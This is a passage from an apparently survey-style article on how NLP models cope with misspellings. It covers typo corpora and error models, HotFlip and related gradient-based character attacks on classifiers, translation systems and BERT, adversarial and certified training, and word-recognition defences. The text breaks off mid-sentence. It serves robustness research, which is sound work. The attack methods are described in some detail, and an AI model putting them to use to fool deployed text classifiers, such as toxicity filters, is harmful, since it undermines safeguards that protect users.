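With 30% of the test words misspelled, the score of Passban and colleagues' subword model from German to English fell from 28.04 to 11.48. The extra training raised it to 27.51, recovering about 97% of the loss. From English to German, it recovered 60%. These figures look far better than those of Karpukhin and colleagues, but Passban and colleagues took the training and test errors from the same lists, which Belinkov and Bisk had compiled, so the model could again have memorised most of the German misspellings.

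Passban and colleagues also tested three more elaborate methods:

- The model writes the correct spelling of the misspelled word after its translation during training.
- A second output channel writes the corrections separately.
- A second, frozen encoder reads the clean sentence, and the training penalises the main encoder when its summary of the misspelled sentence differs. This is a form of consistency loss, applied inside the model instead of to its final output.

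None of the three methods was best throughout. For the subword model at 30% noise, all three scored within 0.8 points of ordinary training on misspelled text. The errors in the training data seem to have mattered more than the method used to train on them.

The most realistic test comes from *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021). It used 2,223 Czech sentences collected from users of the translation site reverso.net, with the users' mistakes left in, along with corrected versions and English translations. A transformer trained on clean text scored 50.9 on the corrected sentences and 43.3 on the originals. Training on a mixture of clean and artificially noised text raised the score on the originals to 47.0, recovering about half of the loss, and lowered the score on the corrected sentences slightly, to 50.5.

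That is more than twice the share that Karpukhin and colleagues regained in Czech, and the training errors did not come from the test sentences. But Náplava and colleagues used corrected Czech texts by schoolchildren, language learners and people in web discussions to estimate how often each kind of mistake occurs, rather than making edits uniformly at random. Their program also changed accents, capital letters, punctuation and word order. Their result shows that artificial errors can prepare a translation system for real ones, though some of the gain may come from mistakes other than misspellings.

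## Where realistic misspellings come from

To imitate real errors, researchers need a record of what people wrote and what they meant to write. Corrections provide both, so most collections of misspellings are built from corrections. These collections leave out errors that nobody noticed or bothered to fix.

### Collections of corrected errors

Wikipedia keeps the old versions of its articles, and a program can compare them to find words that an editor replaced. Belinkov and Bisk took their French misspellings from WiCoPaCo, a corpus of such replacements, and some of their German ones from a similar collection, RWSE. The French list covers 65,156 words and the Czech list 6,036, both far more than the German list. Most changes in WiCoPaCo correct an accent, a homophone or a verb form, errors that a writer can easily overlook when rereading. Slips that writers fixed before saving the page do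 not appear in the revision history.

*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) compiled lists of typos, called WikiTypo, from Wikipedia edits in six languages after inspecting 320,000 pages. The lists pair removed words with added words one edit away, and range from 3,300 pairs for Hindi to 15,000 for German. Many Wikipedia edits aren't corrections, however. One German example turns "hören" (to hear) into "hörten" (heard), which could just as well come from an editor changing the tense of a sentence. The researchers used Levenshtein distance, which counts a swap of two letters as two edits, so the lists should contain no swaps and nothing as far off as "nite" for "night". Misspelled names were also rare, so the researchers had to use artificial keyboard errors to test models that find names in text.

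In *GitHub Typo Corpus*, Hagiwara and Mita (2019) collected corrections that people had labelled as typos. Programmers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, attach a short message to each change. Hagiwara and Mita searched 43,462 projects for messages containing the word "typo", removed the program code and kept 353,055 pairs of lines from before and after the change. They expected less vandalism than on Wikipedia because project members often review each other's changes, but their classifier still judged about a quarter of the English pairs to be changes of meaning. In a sample of the genuine English corrections, only 39% of the errors were misspellings, and the rest involved punctuation, capital letters, grammar and so on. The corpus is also 96% English, partly because they searched for an English word.

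Search logs contain typos that users went on to correct. In *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021) used 94 million queries from the business software company HubSpot. They looked for pairs of queries that the same user entered close together and that were one edit apart. If one query was at least 15 times as popular as the other, they treated the rarer one as a typo. This produced about 195,000 pairs, of which 39% were substitutions, 33% insertions, 18% deletions and 11% swaps.

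Their filters affect these shares. They dropped pairs in which the supposed typo was the beginning of the correct query, since "jac" may just be an unfinished "jack". This removed every typo with a missing last letter. They also dropped typos made up entirely of known words, so the collection lacks the real-word errors that Jurafsky and Martin put at 25% to 40% of the total.

In corpora of learner essays, an annotator marks the errors, so they can include ones the writer didn't notice. But learners make more errors than other writers, and different kinds. The Czech essays in CzeSL contain confusions between consonants such as z and s, wrong word endings and colloquial forms. MERLIN, which supplied the rest of Belinkov and Bisk's German errors, also consists of learners' writing. Náplava and colleagues report errors of all kinds, including grammar, in 22% of the words in Czech learners' essays,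 16% in Czech web discussions and 6% in essays by native-speaking students.

Lists of common misspellings, such as Wikipedia's, are another source. They usually give each misspelling and its correction, but not how often people make the mistake.

### What an error loses when it moves

The GitHub corpus keeps each error in its original line, as in "Complain if any thread trys to lock". A list would keep only "trys" and "tries". Researchers use lists anyway because they need misspelled text with correct answers, such as translations or labels, and such text is scarce. It is much easier to take clean text that already has these answers and copy misspellings into it.

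A misspelling copied into a new sentence loses the context in which the error happened. "Hörten" is a correct German word, and if a program puts it into a random sentence in place of "hören", the result may be ungrammatical or mean something else. Copying also changes how often each error occurs. Belinkov and Bisk chose among a word's listed misspellings with equal probability, so a rare slip was as likely as a common one. Copying can also combine a language learner's phonetic spelling with a native speaker's typing slip in one sentence, though few real writers would produce both.

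Words that are not on the list of misspellings always stay correct. Belinkov and Bisk could replace about 40% of the words in their German text, but only 25% of those longer than four letters, even though writers tend to make more typos in longer words.

### From counts to an error model

An error model avoids this last problem because it can misspell any word. In *NAT*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020) describe a simple kind, a table of how often each character turns into another. They align erroneous text with its corrected version using the fewest possible edits, so the a in "whale" lines up with nothing in "whle". They then count what happened to every character.

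Here is an invented example for a language with three letters, based on 1,000 words of three letters each:

| Intended | Wrote a | Wrote e | Wrote s | Wrote nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 960 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 1,000 |
| e | 12 | 955 | 13 | 20 | 1,000 |
| s | 8 | 12 | 970 | 10 | 1,000 |
| nothing | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3,988 | 4,000 |

The last row counts insertions. A three-letter word has four places where an extra letter could appear, one before the first letter and one after each of the three. Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability, so a writer who means "a" writes "e" 1.5% of the time.

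To misspell "sea", the program goes through the word's three letters and four gaps and draws a result for each from the matching row. The word comes out unchanged with probability 0.970 × 0.955 × 0.960 × 0.997⁴, or about 88%. It becomes "see" about 1.4% of the time.

The table treats each character separately, so it cannot represent a swap as a single event. The program writes "esa" only if it happens to make two matching errors, which it does in less than 0.02% of copies. Kuznetsov and Urdiales avoid this by using separate probabilities for the edit type, its position and the wrong letter. They take these from the search logs, where typos tended to fall towards the end of the query.

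Independent draws also spread errors too evenly. In *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021) found that when optical character recognition (OCR) software read scanned pages, some passages had no errors while others were barely legible. Their earlier table gave most sentences a similar, moderate error rate. Náplava and colleagues vary the rate by drawing one for each sentence before inserting errors. They also estimate separate error frequencies for different groups of writers, such as native speakers and learners.

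The 2021 study replaced the table with a neural network that translates correct text into erroneous text, one character at a time. To train it, Namysl and colleagues turned ten million sentences into images, using 90 fonts and random distortions, and had the OCR program Tesseract read them back. Unlike the table, the network can learn that an error depends on the surrounding letters. But it needs a very large number of examples, and no program can generate human misspellings the way Tesseract generates OCR errors.

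### Keyboard models

A keyboard layout gives some idea of likely slips without any collection of errors. The generator MulTypo, from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, combines layouts for twelve languages with findings from research on typing:

- It chooses words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one.
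- It never picks the first letter of a word, and it gives the last letter twice the weight of the second.
- It makes insertions 15.25% of the time and each of the other three edit types 28.25% of the time.
- It takes wrong letters from the keys directly to the left and right, and it swaps only letters that a touch typist would type with different hands.
- It leaves numbers alone, including number words such as "three".

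In each of twelve languages, at least 15 people judged whether the errors in 30 sentences looked natural. MulTypo had made the errors in half of the sentences, and a program that ignored keyboard layout had made the rest. English readers judged 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural on average, compared with 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic, where the other program did slightly better.

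This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the instructions described natural typos as ones people might make on a physical keyboard and gave adjacent-key errors as an example. Those errors are the main feature that distinguishes MulTypo from its rival. The test also included no real typos, so it can't show how close MulTypo comes to them. In a separate test, a language model scored higher with MulTypo's errors than with errors copied from WikiTypo in 13 of 15 comparisons. MulTypo's errors may therefore be milder than those in real edits, although some WikiTypo pairs are changes of meaning.

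Keyboard models also leave out errors like "nite", which come from not knowing the spelling.

### How much simple edits can cover

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) found in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* that the four edit types can account for 64% of the natural misspellings in Belinkov and Bisk's lists for Czech, 80% for German and 70% for French. Single swaps were the least common type in all three languages, although they are among the most popular forms of synthetic noise.

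Karpukhin and colleagues' counts of single edits, from similar sources, add up to a smaller share of errors, about 55% for Czech, 66% for German and 36% for French. Their counts give common misspellings more weight. Ebrahimi and colleagues also mention errors with two flips, so their figures may include words with more than one edit. On either count, a sizeable share of real errors involves more than one edit.

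A program that picks letters uniformly can produce every one-letter substitution, but it will produce the common ones far too rarely. Realistic error models are meant to correct these frequencies.

### Does realistic noise train better?

Training on random edits doesn't fully prepare a model for natural misspellings, even when the edit types occur in natural proportions. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a translation model on random edits in the proportions they had found in natural errors. On natural misspellings, the model regained 20% of the lost BLEU score in German, 13% in French and 5% in Czech. Karpukhin and colleagues had regained 50%, 28% and 21% with equal proportions of each edit type. The two studies used different models and amounts of noise, so this doesn't mean that natural proportions do harm.

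The clearest gain from realistic typos is in spelling correction. Kuznetsov and Urdiales trained identical correctors on either realistic or uniformly random typos. Realistic training raised the share of correct answers from 43.7% to 56.8% on search typos, but by only two to four points on misspellings from Wikipedia, Aspell (a spell checker) and the Birkbeck collection.

The larger gain is somewhat inflated because the error statistics and the test both came from the same search typos. The uniform program was also a weak baseline. It drew its wrong letters from both capitals and lower-case letters, so about half of them would have been capitals. The correctors trained on realistic errors also changed correct text slightly more often, by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

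A corrector has to recover the exact word, so the details of the error probably matter more for it than for a model that can work from the gist. The two studies by Namysl, Behnke and Köhler tested the second kind of model on finding and classifying names in news text. They scored it by F1, a number from 0 to 100 that falls when the model misses names or reports false ones.

In the 2020 study, Namysl and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean text and text with uniformly random edits. This raised their best English model's score on copied misspellings from 75.1 to 83.6, closing half the gap to its score of 92.1 on clean text. When they replaced the uniform edits with the true frequencies of OCR errors and tested on OCR errors, the models did "at most slightly better". The researchers concluded that it isn't necessary to know the exact error distribution in advance.

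They returned to the question in 2021 because they suspected that the table had not been realistic enough. These are the F1 scores for the different kinds of training noise, with the share of misread or misspelled words in brackets:

| Test text | No noise | Uniform edits | Confusion table | Neural generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.5 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.8 |
| Tesseract 4 (3.5%) | 91.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.4 |
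| Tesseract 4 (14.9%) | 85.6 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Tesseract 4 (16.4%) | 84.7 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 89.4 |
| Tesseract 3 (22.7%) | 80.5 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| Copied human misspellings (15.5%) | 88.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.9 |

The generator had learned to imitate the errors of Tesseract 4. On the two more heavily damaged texts from that program, training with uniform edits scored about three points higher than training without noise, and training with the generator scored another 1.3 or 1.4 points above that. On text from the previous version of Tesseract, the generator had no advantage over uniform edits. On human misspellings, the three kinds of noise scored within 0.15 points of each other, about as much as repeated runs of the same method varied. In a second task, labelling words by part of speech, the generator did worse than the simple table on human misspellings.

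Realism helped when the training and test errors came from the same source, but most of the benefit came from having any noise at all. The result for human misspellings has two weaknesses. The generator had learned OCR errors, so the experiment did not test a good model of human ones. Namysl and colleagues also note that they picked the test misspellings from lists with equal probability, so a model that had learned which errors are common would not score higher for it.

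The amount of noise may matter more than its exact composition. Náplava and colleagues inserted errors typical of Czech native speakers and of Czech learners into the same texts. When the two kinds of text had the same share of edited words, translation quality fell by similar amounts. But at each group's actual error rate, the native speakers' text had 6% of its words edited and the learners' text had 27%. The translation model had trained on clean text. If the same is true of training on noise, a developer would gain more from finding out how often users make mistakes than from modelling precisely which ones they make.

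## Training on character flips chosen by gradient

None of the text errors described so far depended on the model being trained. Adversarial training needs the edit that most raises the current model's loss, which is slow to find by trial and error. A 200-character news item written in a 70-symbol alphabet has 13,800 possible single-character flips, and the model would have to run on each one to find the worst. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effects of all these flips at once from the model's gradients.

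### Estimating the effect of a flip

A character-level model receives each letter as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per symbol of the alphabet, where the entry for that letter is 1 and the rest are 0. If the alphabet is a, b and c, then a is (1, 0, 0) and b is (0, 1, 0), so changing a to b means adding the vector (−1, 1, 0).

In ordinary training, a forward pass runs the model on a text and computes the loss. A backward pass then computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The backward pass can also continue to the input and give the partial derivative of the loss with respect to every entry of every one-hot vector. HotFlip multiplies these derivatives by the difference vector. Only two entries of that vector aren't zero, so the estimated change in loss from turning letter a at position i into letter b is

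`ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_i(b) − ∂J/∂x_i(a)`

Here J is the loss and x_i(b) is the entry for letter b in the vector at position i.

Suppose a model reads the word "cab" and the backward pass gives these invented derivatives:

| Position | Current letter | Entry for a | Entry for b | Entry for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | a | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | b | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

For each possible flip, the program subtracts the current letter's derivative from the new letter's:

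| New word | Calculation | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| aab | 0.5 − 0.2 | +0.3 |
| bab | −0.1 − 0.2 | −0.3 |
| cbb | 0.3 − (−0.4) | +0.7 |
| ccb | 0.1 − (−0.4) | +0.5 |
| caa | 0.2 − 0.6 | −0.4 |
| cac | 0.9 − 0.6 | +0.3 |

The program picks "cbb". The largest derivative in the first table is 0.9, for a c in the third position, but the b already there has a derivative of 0.6, so that flip gains only 0.3.

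All six estimates come from one forward and one backward pass. The 13,800 estimates for the news item also take only one of each, so the method saves a lot of time there.

The estimates can be wrong, however. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but a flip is a full step from one letter to another, and the slope of the loss may change along the way. In the example, "cbb" might raise the loss by only 0.1 and "ccb" by 0.8, and the program would have to run the model on both to detect this.

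### Insertions, deletions and longer attacks

HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of flips. The model stores each word in a row of slots, with padding after the last letter. Inserting a b after the c in "cab" gives "cbab", which changes the second slot from a to b, the third from b to a, and the fourth from padding to b. The estimates for the first two flips are +0.7 and −0.4. If the third is +0.1, the total is +0.4. A deletion works the same way, but the later letters move left.

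A chain of many flips tends to get a larger total than a single flip, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the total by the length of the difference vector, which is √(2N) for N flips. The insertion then scores 0.4/√6, or about 0.16, and the flip to "cbb" scores 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. The score is probably less reliable for an insertion near the start of a long word, because it sums separate estimates for almost every letter.

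To make several edits, a program could take the best one, compute new gradients for the altered text, and repeat. This greedy search can get stuck with a first edit that combines badly with later ones. A beam search keeps several partly edited texts at each step, extends each of them, and again keeps only the best. HotFlip ranks them by the sum of the estimates along the way:

`score = ΔJ(edit 1, original text) + ΔJ(edit 2, text after edit 1) + ...`

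With ten texts in the beam and 20 edits, this takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes for the news item above. Computing the true loss for every possible flip at every step would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) compared versions of this search on a classifier that detects toxic comments. To change the classifier's answer, random flipping needed 56 flips on average, greedy search needed 13.8, a beam of five needed 4.6, and a beam of ten needed 4.5. Another version used gradients only to make a shortlist of flips, then ran the model on those candidates. It needed 3.2 flips but took about four times as long per flip as the beam of ten. Most of beam search's advantage came from comments that repeat a swear word many times. On the other 85% of comments, greedy search and both beams needed about 2.2 flips.

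### A news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, which has 120,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts about world events, sports, business, and science and technology. Their classifier processed words with the same kind of letter filters as Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN. The attacker used beam search with a width of ten and could change up to 10% of the characters in a text. It could not turn a word into another word from the model's vocabulary, since that might change the meaning.

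Sometimes a single flip changed the classifier's label. It labelled a report about the anniversary of Soweto as world news with 57% confidence, but as science and technology with 95% confidence after "mood" became "mooP". Successful attacks changed about 4% of the characters on average. The changes had little effect on human readers. Crowd workers had a median accuracy of 87.5% on unaltered texts and 85.7% on altered texts, all of which had fooled the classifier.

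Single letters matter so much partly because a typo can make one word resemble another in the model's internal representations, which adds misleading evidence. When "local" became "loral", the closest words included "moral" and "coral". When "lowered" became "owered", they included "powered" and "empowered".

For adversarial training, Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped 20% of the characters in each training text and added the altered texts to the clean ones. They used only flips because insertions and deletions take longer to estimate, and they also attacked the trained models with only flips. They compared this with training on random flips and with an older method that adds noise to the numbers representing each character. That noise depends on the model because it points in the direction that raises the loss, but the altered numbers usually don't correspond to any real letter.

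| Added to clean training text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.16% |
| Random flips | 95.63% |
| Noise in the character representations | 87.43% |
| Flips chosen by HotFlip | 69.32% |

Training on random flips barely helped, probably because it seldom includes the few harmful combinations of flips. HotFlip training worked much better, without raising the error rate on clean text. But more than two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded, leaving the model roughly 28% accurate under attack.

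Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the training and test attacks. To save time, the training attack computes the gradients once and makes all the highest-ranked flips together. It estimates each flip's effect as if the rest of the text stayed the same, so the estimates can be far off when a fifth of the letters change at once. The test attack computes new gradients after every flip and compares ten alternatives. The model was therefore trained on texts with many badly chosen flips and tested on texts with fewer, better chosen ones.

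This explanation is plausible, but they did not train a model against the beam search to check it. The number of edits allowed may matter too. An attacker who can change 20 letters in a short news item has many ways to succeed, so a model might remain vulnerable even after training on the stronger attack.

### Trying every allowed typo

To measure worst-case accuracy directly, rather than accuracy under one attack, researchers have to allow few enough edits to try them all. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) allowed each character to change only into one particular neighbour on the keyboard. Even so, one test sentence had about 1.4 million versions with up to three typos.

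They trained small character-level classifiers on sentences from film reviews and on AG News. The table gives their accuracy under a HotFlip attack and when the researchers tried every allowed combination of typos:

| Training | Reviews, HotFlip attack | Reviews, every typo | News, HotFlip attack | News, every typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 36.5% | 10.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| Random typos | 37.8% | 13.7% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
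| HotFlip typos | 74.9% | 25.8% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| Interval bounds | 73.1% | 73.1% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

The limits were three typos for reviews and two for news. On news, HotFlip training raised worst-case accuracy by 16.5 points, more than twice the gain from random typos. On reviews, the trained model gets only about a quarter of the sentences right under every allowed typo, even though its accuracy under the HotFlip attack is almost as high as on clean text. For example, HotFlip failed to find that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" turned a negative prediction into a positive one. Review sentences are short, so one or two words often decide the answer, while a news item usually contains many clues to its topic.

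The last row shows that the model could do much better. Instead of searching for a bad typo, training with interval bounds calculates the lowest and highest value that each number inside the model could take under any allowed combination of typos. It carries these ranges through to the output and trains the model on the worst result they permit. The ranges are wider than necessary, so the method can train against outcomes that no typo would produce, and it somewhat reduced accuracy on clean reviews. The ranges are also likely to grow with each layer, and Huang and colleagues used only networks with a few layers.

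Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni ran similar tests with more types of edit in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020). On AG News, they allowed up to two swaps and two neighbouring-key substitutions in the first 35 characters. Worst-case accuracy was 60.1% after clean training, 68.2% after training on random edits and 84.9% after HotFlip training. On film reviews, they allowed up to one insertion and one substitution. When they tried every allowed edit, accuracy was practically equal after HotFlip training (33.4%) and random training (33.8%). Testing only with HotFlip attacks made HotFlip training look better, at 70.4% against 57.0%.

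Guaranteeing correct answers is even harder when any character can change, appear or disappear. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) proved that a specially trained classifier was right on every version within one edit for 38.8% of AG News texts, and within two edits for 13.9%. These are lower limits, so the true worst-case accuracy may be higher.

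### One edit in every word

In their 2018 translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues made the training attack faster and added swaps. The attack uses gradients to pick the best edit for each word separately, then makes all the edits at once. It needs only one forward and one backward pass per batch of sentences, and training took about three times as long as usual. They used the TED talks and the same kind of character-based model as Belinkov and Bisk.

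To test the estimates, they made the highest-ranked flip in every word of the German test sentences and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean the estimates ranked the sentences perfectly. This moderate correlation may overstate how well the method works, because both quantities are sums over the words of a sentence and so tend to be larger for long sentences. The correlation also compares different sentences, whereas the attack has to rank different edits of the same word.

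Edits chosen by gradient did not do much more damage to a model trained on clean text than random edits did. With one flip per word, the German BLEU score was 4.50 for chosen flips and 6.87 for random ones. For deletions, the scores were 5.63 and 5.73, and random swaps were slightly more harmful than chosen ones. The model already failed on almost any text with an error in every word, so choosing edits by gradient could do little further damage. The choice also matters less for swaps and deletions because each word has only a few of them, compared with hundreds of possible flips.

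Gradients helped more when the attacker wanted a specific mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention a Palestinian man whom police wrongly arrested after Facebook's translation system confused two Arabic words that differ by one character and turned "good morning" into "attack them". In one of their experiments, the attacker tried to remove a chosen word from the English translation. For German source text, this took an average of 1.9 character changes with gradients and 6.5 with random edits.

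They then trained one model on random edits and another on chosen ones, with the edit types in the proportions they had found in natural misspellings. These are the BLEU scores for German, along with those of models trained on other kinds of noise:

| Trained on | Natural errors | Keyboard | Full scramble | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 17.24 | 10.36 | 4.20 | 6.78 | 5.50 |
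| Random edits | 20.22 | 23.84 | 6.29 | 27.35 | 10.79 |
| Chosen edits | 21.72 | 26.23 | 7.75 | 27.38 | 26.51 |
| Scrambles, keyboard and natural errors | 29.78 | 27.83 | 28.88 | 10.30 | 6.14 |
| Chosen edits, scrambles and natural errors | 31.11 | 23.91 | 28.95 | 26.38 | 25.06 |

Training on random edits raised scores on natural errors by about three points over clean training, and training on chosen edits added another 1.5. The extra gain was 2.1 points in French and 1.4 in Czech. Models trained on chosen edits regained 31% of the loss from natural errors in German, 24% in French and 16% in Czech. These shares are smaller than those Karpukhin and colleagues regained with random edits alone.

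The extra gain may come from clean sentences rather than from the gradients, because the model trained on chosen edits also saw clean sentences during training. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't mention clean sentences for the model trained on random edits, and that model scored 3.5 points lower on clean text. Most words in the natural-error test are spelled correctly, so better translation of clean words could account for the whole 1.5-point difference on that test. It could also account for the 2.4-point difference on the keyboard test, though nearly every word in that test contains an error. A model trained on equal parts clean text and random edits would have been a fairer comparison.

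Training on either kind of edit did not prepare a model for full scrambling. Both models scored below 8 on scrambled text, while a model trained on scrambles scored 30.70. Finding a more harmful single edit doesn't make the training text more like scrambled text.

The largest difference by far is in the last column, where the model trained on chosen edits scored 26.51 and the one trained on random edits scored 10.79. This probably overstates the benefit. The test used the same quick attack as the training, and the news experiment suggests that a beam search would have done more damage. Ebrahimi and colleagues also gave the models different test texts. If a model had trained on a particular kind of noise, they added that noise to the test sentences before the attacker edited them. The model trained on random edits therefore apparently faced two rounds of errors, while the model trained on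 chosen edits faced one.

The mixture in the bottom row had the best average in all three languages. Half of its noisy examples were chosen edits, and the other half were scrambles and natural misspellings. High scores on scrambles and natural misspellings are not evidence of transfer, because the model trained on both, and its training misspellings came from the same lists as the test errors. The results do show that a model can learn to resist chosen edits without losing much of what it learns from other noise.

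### Why subword tokenizers block the method

HotFlip needs input with a fixed number of positions and one letter in each. Most current language models instead read word pieces from a tokenizer, and their backward pass stops at those pieces, so it gives no derivatives for individual letters. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the tokenizer keeps "boston" whole but splits "bosfon" into "bo", "sf" and "on". The gradient at the position of "boston" can estimate the effect of substituting another single piece, but not three pieces, which would also shift every later piece by two positions.

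*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared five tokenizers and found that character noise changed the sequence of tokens six to ten times as much as word noise at the same setting. This may be partly because character noise affects more words.

The original calculation still works for replacing one whole piece with another. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses it to find the 50 most promising replacements for a piece, then runs the model on them to compute the actual loss. But replacing a piece can turn a word into a completely different one, so this method does not produce typos.

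Liu and colleagues produced edits that are closer to typos. Their program uses gradients to find the most important words and splits each into at least three pieces. It then uses gradients to choose replacements for the middle pieces that are similar in appearance and length. This can turn "economy" into "econ0my". The program joins the pieces back into text, which the tokenizer splits again before the model processes it. For 31.2% of the words, the new pieces differed from the ones the program had chosen, but most of the attacks still worked.

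On AG News, this attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%, with about 17 character changes per text. After Liu and colleagues added such examples to the training data, accuracy under the attack was 60.3%. The training also helped against DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that edits characters, raising accuracy from 23.7% to 57.9%. However, Liu and colleagues seem to have generated the examples in advance, without updating them as the model changed. Updating them would be very slow, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured an average of 174 seconds per AG News text for this attack on BERT. At that speed, one pass through the 120,000 training texts would take about eight months on their single graphics processor.

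*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) describes a much cheaper shortcut. The program lists every version of a sentence with one changed character, tokenizes each version and looks up the vectors that represent its pieces. It then chooses

`z* = argmax_z ⟨g, E(z) − E(x)⟩`

where E(x) contains the vectors for the clean sentence x, E(z) those for the misspelled version z, and g is the gradient at the clean sentence. The angle brackets mean that the program multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, as HotFlip does with its one-hot vectors. The program doesn't have to run the model on each candidate, so the search adds little to the cost of training.

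The choice may often be poor, though. The same paper finds that many character edits move the vectors far from those of the clean sentence, where a slope-based estimate is least reliable. When an edit changes the number of pieces, the subtraction compares pieces that no longer line up. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried using gradients to choose among misspelled versions with different numbers of pieces, padding the shorter ones with zeros. This attack on BERT succeeded on 86.9% of AG News texts, compared with 98.5% when they ran the model on the candidates instead of using gradients.

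## Correcting the words first instead of training on noise

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and correct the text before it reaches the model. The correction program can learn from ordinary unlabelled text, and the same program can work with many models, including those whose subword tokenizers hinder gradient-based training. Two papers compared this approach with noise training on the same tasks. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a neural network in front of the classifier to predict the intended words. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, used a lookup table that gives easily confused words the same code.

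Both papers require the attacker to keep the first and last letters of every word and to use only lowercase for any new letter. The first rule comes from psychological studies in which people could still read words whose inner letters were jumbled, but it also excludes ordinary typos such as "whael". Abad Rocamora and colleagues later showed that both defences break down when the attacker doesn't have to follow these rules.

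### A recogniser that ignores the order of inner letters

Pruthi and colleagues built on the semi-character network, which represents each word as three lists of 66 numbers, with one number in each list for each possible character. The first list marks the word's first letter, the last list marks its last letter, and the middle list counts the letters in between without recording their order. "Whale" and "wahle" therefore get identical lists, while "whle" and "whalke" each differ from "whale" by one count. As with Belinkov and Bisk's meanChar, some pairs of real words, such as "trial" and "trail", get identical lists too.

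The network reads the sentence in both directions and predicts, for each position, one of 10,000 words or "unknown". Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews in which they had misspelled the words with inner swaps, deletions, insertions and neighbouring-key slips. The reviews contain over 16,000 different words, so the network often has to answer "unknown". They tried three fallbacks for this case:

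- Pass-through keeps the word as the writer typed it.
- The neutral fallback replaces the word with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The background fallback asks a second network, trained on 54,000 other film reviews, which knows 78,470 words.

When every word of at least four letters, except common function words, had a typo, the recogniser got 10.2% of all words wrong with pass-through, 10.6% with the neutral fallback and 6.9% with the background network. The best free spell checker the researchers found, After the Deadline, got 11.2% wrong.

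### One typo against BERT

The main test was sentiment classification with BERT, which got 90.3% of the reviews right on clean text. The attacker could make one edit anywhere in the review, except in short or common words. Pruthi and colleagues tried every allowed edit until one changed the answer, so for a single edit these figures are true worst-case accuracies under their rules:

| Defence | Inner swap | Deletion | Insertion | Neighbouring key | Any of the four |
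|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 59.2% | 46.2% | 54.3% | 45.8% |
| Training on random typos | 68.3% | 62.7% | 43.6% | 57.7% | 41.0% |
| Adversarial training | 69.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 60.1% | 47.0% |
| After the Deadline | 84.5% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 67.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 85.5% | 78.9% | 70.4% | 75.3% | 68.0% |
| Recogniser, background | 89.1% | 79.3% | 76.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
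| Recogniser, neutral | 88.3% | 81.1% | 78.0% | 78.8% | 75.0% |

Training on random typos helped a little against three of the edit types, but it made the model more vulnerable to insertions and so lowered overall accuracy. Adversarial training, which repeatedly added typos that caused the current model to make errors, raised accuracy by about one point, while even an ordinary spell checker raised it by 21. With two edits, accuracy was 24.6% without a defence, 20.2% after adversarial training and 68.0% with the recogniser and neutral fallback. In a small check, people still identified the original sentiment in 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

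Pruthi and colleagues observed that both noise-trained models had low error on their training data but failed on typos in words that were new at test time. Sentiment labels are a weak source of information about spelling. A classifier can learn that the pieces of "beuatiful" belong to a positive review without learning anything that would help it with a misspelled "delightful". The recogniser is trained with the correct spelling of every word, so it has far more chances to learn how misspellings relate to words in general. Part of its advantage also comes from its design, which ignores the order of a word's inner letters. With the neutral fallback, accuracy under inner swaps is therefore exactly the same as with no attack.

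The comparison is somewhat unfair to noise training. The augmented training set included one copy of each review with a single typo, while the recogniser trained on reviews full of typos. Karpukhin and colleagues got good results from random edits in translation, but they altered 40% of the words and drew new errors on every pass. More noise might have helped BERT too.

### Why the most accurate recogniser is not the most robust

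The background fallback makes the fewest errors in recognising words, but BERT was more robust with the neutral one. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. They take one random word in a sentence, misspell it in every allowed way, run each version through the recogniser, and count how many different inputs reach the classifier:

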